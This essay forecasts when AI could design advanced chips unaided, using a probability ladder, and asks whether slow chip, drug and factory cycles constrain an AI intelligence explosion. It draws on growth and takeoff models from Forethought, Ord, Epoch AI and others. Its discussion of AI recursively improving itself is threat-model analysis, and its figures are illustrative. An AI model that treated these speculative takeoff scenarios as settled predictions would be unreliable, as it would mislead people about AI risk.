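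A forecaster can also list the steps that have to happen before an event and give each one a probability and a delay. This shows which assumption produces the date, and the forecaster can revise one step when new evidence arrives without changing the others.

A ladder can make almost anything look unlikely. Four rungs at 80% each give a total probability of 41%, and six give 26%, so a forecaster can lower the answer by splitting the same path into more rungs and still giving each one 80%. Each probability has to assume that the earlier rungs have already happened, which usually makes it higher than people first guess. A ladder also misses routes that its author didn't think of. It is still the best of the three methods for physical products, because it can include steps like trust and fabrication that don't depend on AI's ability.

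### A worked forecast for an advanced chip

The question concerns unaided design of a large commercial chip:

> When will an AI system first take a chip with at least ten billion transistors, on a 5-nanometre or newer process, from a fixed written specification to tape-out without a person writing, editing or choosing any part of the design? The finished chips must meet the specification's targets. The answer is the date of the tape-out that produced them.

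Ten billion transistors is roughly the number in a phone's main processor. People may write the specification, start the software and pay the foundry. If the first chips have a fault, the AI system may correct it and try again.

All the inputs below are illustrative judgements informed by the evidence on chip design, and readers should replace them with better ones. Each rung starts when the previous one ends, and its short, middle and long delays have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%.

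| Rung | Chance it ever happens | Short | Middle | Long | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents verify and lay out full-size blocks without help | 99% | 6 months | 12 | 36 | Fault-free layouts reach about 41,000 cells |
| One system takes a full-size design from specification to finished layout | 99% | 3 months | 6 | 18 | Verkor's agent has done this for a tiny core |
| A company pays for masks with no human edits | 95% | 3 months | 12 | 48 | Masks can cost over $30 million |
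| The system completes a run that leads to working chips | 99% | 3 months | 6 | 18 | A second attempt adds a trip through the fab |

Each of the four rungs has three possible delays, which makes 81 combinations. The delays in each combination, added to the start of 2027, give a date, and the chances multiplied together give the combination's probability. These dates and probabilities form the distribution. The four "ever happens" figures multiply to 92%, so there is an 8% chance that the event never occurs.

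| Percentile | Date |
|---|---|
| 10th | March 2029 |
| 50th | September 2031 |
| 90th | December 2035 |

The calculation gives only a 28% chance by the end of 2029, the date implied by adding up the middle delays, which total three years. The chance is this low because a rung can take years longer than its middle estimate but only months less. People who plan projects by adding up their best guesses routinely underestimate the total for the same reason.

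To find the input that matters most, the next table fixes one rung at its short or long delay and leaves the others uncertain.

| Rung | Median date if short | Median date if long | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents handle full-size blocks | June 2030 | December 2032 | 2.5 years |
| One system does the whole design | December 2030 | March 2032 | 1.25 years |
| A company pays for masks with no human edits | March 2030 | December 2033 | 3.75 years |
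| The run leads to working chips | December 2030 | March 2032 | 1.25 years |

The date depends most on how willing the company is to go without human checks. A few weeks of checking by engineers costs far less than a wasted set of masks, so a company might keep people involved for years after AI could manage without them. If the question allowed 100 hours of human review, much of that delay would disappear and the median would move to around early 2030. That version would be a better test of what AI can do.

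The calculation treats the rungs as independent, but the pace of AI progress would affect several of them at once, so the true range is probably wider than 2029 to 2035. The trend in task length gave 2027 to 2034 for the design work alone. Adding the ladder's allowance for trust to that range brings the two methods into rough agreement.

The processor question for the end of 2028, given with the definition of unaided design, has no minimum size, so its probability should be higher than the 9% this ladder gives for a ten-billion-transistor chip by that date.

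### When the whole cycle halves

Suppose a leading-edge chip takes 37 months from specification to first deployment, counting the hypothetical 24 months before tape-out and the 13 months planned for Jalapeño after it. Halving the cycle would bring it to 18.5 months. Agents that make coding, verification and layout ten times faster would cut the time before tape-out to 8.7 months, for a total of 21.7. Getting below 18.5 would also require faster production. If the chip made two trips through the fab at 50 days each, the total would fall to about 17 months.

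No company has to remove people from the design for this to happen, but other conditions apply instead. The halving should apply to the median project at the large chip designers, because one exceptional project is weak evidence about the industry. The inputs are again illustrative.

| Rung | Chance it ever happens | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents verify and lay out full-size blocks without help | 99% | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
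| Most large designers reorganise projects around agents | 95% | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
| Foundries sell faster production, and teams don't spend the time saved on harder chips | 65% | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| Projects run from start to finish at the new pace | – | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

The 10th percentile date for the halving is mid-2031 and the median is mid-2036, nearly five years after the median for unaided design. There is no 90th percentile date because the halving has only a 61% chance of ever happening. The 65% input matters most. It is low because chip teams have usually used their gains to design harder chips, and because a foundry with full order books has little reason to leave machines idle. Raising it to 90% would move the median to mid-2034. In a pilot by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters both thought the growth of physical computing power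 was unlikely to accelerate significantly, even if AI research sped up.

The last rung applies to every product, since nobody can observe a halved cycle until a project has finished at the new pace. For a metal bracket this takes weeks. A new drug usually takes 16 years, so even a project that starts in January 2027 and goes twice as fast wouldn't finish until 2035.

### Observations that should move the dates

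A useful indicator changes the estimate for a particular rung, and a forecaster can decide in advance by how much. If an agent completes a fault-free layout of a full-size block by mid-2027, and other agents do as well on verification, the delay for the first rung was the short one, and the median for unaided design moves to June 2030. If agents still can't do this at the end of 2029, the median moves to December 2032.

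| What to watch | Earlier if | Later if |
|---|---|---|
| Layout benchmarks | Agents finish designs of over a million cells with no rule violations | Violations persist as designs grow |
| Records of commercial tape-outs | Companies publish falling counts of human edits | An agent's missed fault wastes a set of masks |
| Siemens's survey of chip projects | First-silicon success rises above the 24% of 2022 | It falls below 14% |
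| OpenAI's second chip | It reaches deployment in well under 22 months | It takes as long but is much bigger |
| Rapidus in 2027 | It delivers 2-nanometre wafers in 50 days at a good yield | Mass production slips |
| METR's judgement tasks | Its staff find AI-designed evaluations useful | Only the checkable tasks get longer |
| OpenAI's serving code | Agents complete most tasks unaided | The rate stays near 25% |

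The tape-out records and OpenAI's second chip are the most informative because they cover whole projects. The survey is slower but harder for any one company to influence. A higher METR horizon on checkable tasks should move the dates only a little, since the forecast already assumes rapid progress on those tasks.

Drugs need different indicators. The phase 2 success rate of AI-discovered drugs affects how many drugs reach patients, and rentosertib's enrolment, due to finish in November 2028, will show whether a company using AI can recruit patients on schedule. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked whether, by the end of 2035, the FDA will accept an application to start human trials whose preclinical evidence comes only from simulation. Acceptance would remove about a year of animal tests from the 16-year path. Roche sponsored a question on Good Judgment Open about the number of new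 drugs that AI companies submit for trials. That number could rise quickly without any drug reaching patients sooner, so it should barely change forecasts of elapsed time.

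## What slow physical cycles imply for takeoff arguments

How much slow physical cycles matter depends on the kind of feedback a takeoff argument relies on. A chip design cycle that halves only in the mid-2030s, if it ever does, could be a serious obstacle if the argument relies on better chips. It could matter less if the argument relies on AI companies speeding up their progress by improving software on chips they already own, which needs no new factory.

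### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, describes three loops through which AI could accelerate its own progress. These loops are a useful way to sort the takeoff arguments. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software, and the better AI then improves them further. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so each factory makes better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips.

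| Loop | Time lag | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow | Physical work in each pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for smaller changes | About 50% | 10¹² times | None, apart from running existing chips |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | 10⁶ times | Making new chips and sometimes refitting fabs |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | 10⁵ times | Building fabs and the machines inside them |

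The chances are conditional on AI having fully automated the work in the loop, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. "Room to grow" is how far each loop could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) before reaching physical limits. Forethought calls all these figures very rough.

A feedback loop accelerates if doubling research effort more than doubles the result. Forethought estimates that each doubling of hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. Research that AI could do accounts for only some of those doublings, but probably more than one. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots pushes the loop towards acceleration.

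The slowest loops therefore have the best odds of accelerating. Evidence about fabs and test rigs helps estimate how long each pass takes, but is little help in judging whether one pass makes the next more productive. Forethought also argues that slow steps need not limit the overall pace, because AI will automate the quick steps first and the resulting progress will shorten the slow ones. This argument depends on how much the slow steps can be shortened.

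### Delaying, slowing and preventing a takeoff

Suppose AI progress comes in steps, and each step makes AI so much better at research that the next takes half as long. The first step takes 12 months, the second six and the third three. The table shows how long ten steps would take with different obstacles. Without any speedup, they would take ten years.

| Obstacle | Length of the first four steps, months | Time for ten steps |
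|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 2 years |
| Takeoff starts three years late | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 5 years |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 3 years |
| Every step includes six months of physical work | 18, 12, 9, 7.5 | 7 years |
| Every step takes 20% longer than the one before | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | 26 years |

Of these obstacles, only the last prevents a takeoff. A late start delays it, and the other two slow it in different ways. If each step takes half as long as the one before, making every step 50% longer doesn't change that ratio. Forethought uses this reasoning in an article on training data, arguing that losing human experts as a source of good examples would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Physical work instead adds a fixed time to each step. As the research time shrinks, the fixed time becomes nearly the whole step, and the steps stop getting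 much shorter.

Some models of takeoff predict a singularity, a date by which AI's capability becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that this can happen only if the *generation time*, the time needed to go once round a feedback loop, shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, AI can complete only a limited number of passes before a given date, however much each pass adds to its capability.

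A minimum generation time still allows extremely fast growth. If each pass multiplies AI's capability by the same factor, growth speeds up while the passes get shorter, then settles at a steady exponential rate. That rate could be many times today's, so ruling out a singularity does little to reassure anyone worried about the speed of change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), another mathematical treatment, similarly finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit once research is fast enough, and that rising difficulty can later end the acceleration.

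Ord's examples of generation times range from seconds for redesigning the program that surrounds a model, to months for developing a better training method, to decades for developing a successor to EUV lithography. The shortest loops probably run out of improvements quickly, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good.

### Software progress with a fixed stock of chips

The simplest model of the software loop assumes that companies add no chips at all. Ord writes it as

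$$\dot A=\delta\,(CA)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the stock of chips. Their product, CA, is the amount of AI research labour the chips can run. λ measures how well extra researchers add to progress without duplicating one another's work, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and δ sets the scale. Progress accelerates if λ/β, usually called r, is greater than 1. The stock of chips affects how fast the loop starts but does not appear in this condition.

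*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because hardware improvements usually have to wait years for manufacturing and construction. It cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. At those values, with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

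The equation treats research as pure thought, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Epoch AI has argued that this could stop the software loop early. Its argument uses a standard production formula in which a parameter ρ plays the same role as θ in Benjamin Jones's model. If thinking and computing count equally and computing stays fixed, the fastest possible progress is

$$\text{maximum speed}=2^{-1/\rho}\quad\text{for }\rho<0$$

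times the present pace. Epoch AI took ρ = −0.4 from a study of labour and machinery in US manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about six times. At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, and at ρ = −0.2 it is 32. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a ρ closer to zero. Studies of factories measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They also cover small changes in the ratio of labour to machinery, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many powers of ten. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible and puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

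The disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative, more efficient algorithms don't help much, because the largest runs keep growing. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress has continued. This is good evidence that small experiments are useful, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, since total computing power and the number of researchers both grew quickly over the same decade.

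Forethought's article on data acknowledges that some new algorithms work well only in models trained with more computing power. If software progress would have been half as fast without growth in computing power, r would also halve. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would then fall to 0.6 to 0.95, all too low for acceleration.

Forethought tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite compute bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. That seems right, because AI companies hold most of the data needed to settle the question.

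Physical design cycles affect the software loop only through the number of chips available. If the loop finished within a year, almost every chip it used would have been designed before it began, so the speed of chip design during that year would make little difference. Each pass through the loop would take at least as long as training a model, so at three months per training run a company could complete at most four passes a year. Companies can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving a finished model, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

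### A growth model with all the loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research and the wider economy together. Discoveries in one field raise the productivity of research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. That depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how fast ideas get harder to find in each field, and the share of tasks AI has automated.

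In a simplified model, the total gain from an improvement in AI rises steeply near the threshold where each improvement leads, through all the feedbacks, to another of equal size. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the total is twice the first improvement. If each is 90% as large, the total is ten times the first, and at 100% it grows without limit.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13% of tasks if AI automates every sector equally. Automating 8% is enough to double steady growth. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production, because computer hardware has kept improving with relatively little extra research effort.

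Their best-known result comes from a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. The 5% assumption is modest, since AI agents already do a larger share of some chip design work and much of hardware research takes place on computers.

The treatment of time is a weaker part of the argument. Like most growth models, this one treats change as continuous, so a discovery about chips starts to raise productivity as soon as someone makes it. In practice, the discovery has to be built into a chip first. If a leading-edge chip takes 37 months from specification to first deployment, six years allow about two full cycles. Cutting the design stage to one month would allow five. Six years probably allow only one round of building new fabs.

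How much these delays change the six-year result depends on the software loop. If software research is strong enough to accelerate by itself, slow hardware barely affects the date. If it falls slightly short of that threshold and needs better chips to cross it, growth is delayed at every pass until those chips are ready. Near the threshold, the date is very sensitive to the assumptions, and Davidson and colleagues say output could take many decades to explode. Under Ord's theorem, any minimum generation time would replace the singularity with very fast but finite growth.

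The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, since it assumes ρ = 0, which lets plentiful AI work always make up for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues show that explosive growth is still possible with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. For physical engineering, the corresponding question is how soon machines can build and test products without people, which is much harder to forecast than progress in chip design.

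### Chip generations per decade

The chip technology loop works only if better AI produces better chips, which then run the AI that designs the next ones. The table assumes that designers start each generation only when the previous one is running. The baseline is the same 37-month chip, with 24 months of design and later stages that take as long as Jalapeño's. Volume production comes a year after first deployment.

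| Change | Months per generation, to first deployment | Generations per decade | Months per generation, to volume | Generations per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 3.2 | 49 | 2.4 |
| Design takes one month | 14 | 8.6 | 26 | 4.6 |
| Fabrication and later stages take half as long | 30.5 | 3.9 | 36.5 | 3.3 |
| Both | 7.5 | 16 | 13.5 | 8.9 |

The columns for volume production are the better guide to takeoff, because a few early chips add little to an AI company's computing power. Making design 24 times faster would nearly double the number of generations per decade. After that, even instant design would add only a fraction of a generation, but halving the time spent on the later stages would nearly double the number again.

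More generations help only if each is much better than the last. Forethought estimates that chip technology has room for a million-fold improvement, or about 20 doublings. If every generation doubled performance, bringing 20 generations to volume production would take 82 years at the present pace, 43 years with one-month design and 23 years with both changes. Acceleration from chips alone would therefore look slow compared with acceleration from software, even with excellent AI designers.

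Those figures may still overstate the gains from each generation. If new manufacturing processes kept arriving about every three years, as TSMC's latest did, a decade with nine chip generations would include only three or four new processes. Designers would have to get the rest of the gains from changes in architecture.

Overlapping projects would not shorten the loop, since the AI that helps design each chip would still run on chips from several launches earlier.

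### Getting more computing power

AI progress also depends on how many chips companies buy. Epoch AI argues that growth in computing power will slow as the purchases get bigger. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because they can't be sure of the return. They are more likely to pay for a smaller increase, see what the resulting AI earns, and decide on the next one. Each round takes longer than the last because the company needs things that take longer to build.

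| What the AI company needs | Investment in computing power | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing on trend, the company would have a trillion-dollar stock of chips in about 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

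The slowdown isn't yet visible in the world's total AI computing power. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI's own data showing that this total has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Investors have also been bolder than the argument assumes, and xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But part of the growth in computing power comes from AI chips taking factory capacity from other products, which can't continue indefinitely. ASML plans to raise its output of EUV machines by about 30% a year.

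Longer lead times would mainly delay takeoff, by slowing the progress needed before AI can automate research and leaving fewer chips for the software feedback loop when it starts. They would be a much bigger problem for an argument that relies on chip production, because each round of that feedback loop would include building fabs.

### Research that can't be split up

Adding researchers speeds up a project only if they can work on different parts of it at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

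Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, so they leave out limits on how much research can be done in parallel. Trammell extends these models to include the technology that lets researchers divide their work, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. In the extended model, what happens after AI automates research depends on how fast this technology improves.

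If it improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard prediction of an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes more slowly. If it only supports ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without accelerating it further. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion but says the usual evidence about when that will happen is incomplete.

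AI research also has steps that can't be done in parallel, because some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating one another's work. They may coordinate better than people, since copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to find the point at which extra agents stop helping.

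Yield learning in a fab is also slowed by waiting, because each round needs the wafers from the last. Surrogate models and self-driving labs are examples of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, so a forecaster can estimate how fast this technology is improving by tracking how many physical rounds projects need.

### Weak links in the economy

Even if AI became extremely capable, the economy might grow only modestly faster because some tasks could hold back the rest. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist (not the Benjamin Jones whose model of research tasks appears earlier), calls these tasks "weak links". *AI and Our Economic Future* uses computing as an example. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

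Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much this matters. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy, output would rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where σ measures how easily some tasks can make up for others. At σ = 0.5, which corresponds to θ = −1 in Benjamin Jones's model, the exponent is 1 and the formula is Amdahl's law. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which makes bottlenecks stronger. With that value, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by 18%. At σ = 0.5 the gain would be 50%.

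In a model where automation spreads over time, growth speeds up only to about 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite, but not until around 2060.

The result is very different if some tasks always need people. Suppose machines become infinitely good at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%, such as rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. At σ = 0.3, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

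Growth forecasts depend heavily on how quickly AI takes over tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. Even they call this measurement "heroic", though they check their historical results with half that rate and with other values of σ. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Jones's fastest scenario has 13%.

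Tasks that hold back economic growth don't necessarily hold back AI research. A company could improve its AI a thousandfold while most people still waited for builders, nurses and drug trials, because the software loop doesn't depend on those tasks. Since economic growth does depend on them, the slow physical cycles of batteries, drugs and aircraft are a much better argument against explosive growth in the economy than against explosive progress in AI.

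### Robots that build robots

The main reply to the argument about weak links is that AI will eventually do physical work too. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers and reorganises factories. Forethought thinks this might raise physical output about tenfold, partly because many office workers would move to manual jobs. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines build things even faster.

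Forethought expects the feedback loop in physical production to start later than the software loop and to run more slowly. Robots improve more slowly than AI, and a company can copy a trained model millions of times at once but has to build every robot. Forethought estimates the pace from US factories, which each year produce goods worth about half the value of their buildings and machines. If factories made only more factories, they would therefore double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

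Two other estimates fall in the same range. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, a wartime-like surge in demand might cut the doubling time of established robot types to between 10 and 16 months. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, so all of these forecasts require growth to speed up sharply.

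Forethought expects robot production to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. If robots followed the pattern of the economy as a whole, the doubling time would halve after every three doublings. Starting from a two-year doubling time, production would take 10.5 years to double nine times, a 512-fold increase. But the factories have to be built first, and Epoch AI finds that a new one usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. If construction kept every doubling to at least a year, the same nine doublings would take 12 years.

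Building time is a weak objection to the early part of an industrial explosion, because the minimum adds only a year and a half at that point, but it is a strong objection to the later part. Forethought bases its upper limit, doublings in days or weeks, on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days. Machines as complex as a chip fab would have to be built in a completely different way to approach that pace.

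The more immediate question is when the first stage without human workers can start. That stage requires robots that can run for long periods unaided and do every task in the supply chain, including repairing one another. Battery laboratories still struggle to fully automate a much simpler cycle of making and testing.

### Three scenarios and the physical evidence

Forethought finds three combinations of the loops fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology aren't enough to accelerate progress, which speeds up only after robots automate chip production, starting at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becoming very fast. In the bumpy scenario, software raises effective compute about a thousandfold, then progress slows until the chip loops take over. In the rapid scenario, software brings at least a millionfold gain within months, and the resulting AI shortens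 the physical delays so much that the chip loops start before progress slows noticeably.

Slow physical cycles count most against the rapid scenario. An AI system that finished improving its own software could design a better chip in a week, but it would then have to wait for a foundry to make it. First use would come 13 months later at Jalapeño's planned pace, or about eight and a half months later with the faster fabrication Rapidus promises. Volume production would take longer.

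It therefore seems likely that progress will pause for a year or more between the end of a software explosion and the first large supply of better chips, unless software gains continue until those chips arrive. This favours the bumpy scenario over the rapid one, but it is little evidence about whether a software explosion will happen or how dangerous one would be. A thousandfold gain in effective compute within a year would transform AI before any of the better chips arrived.
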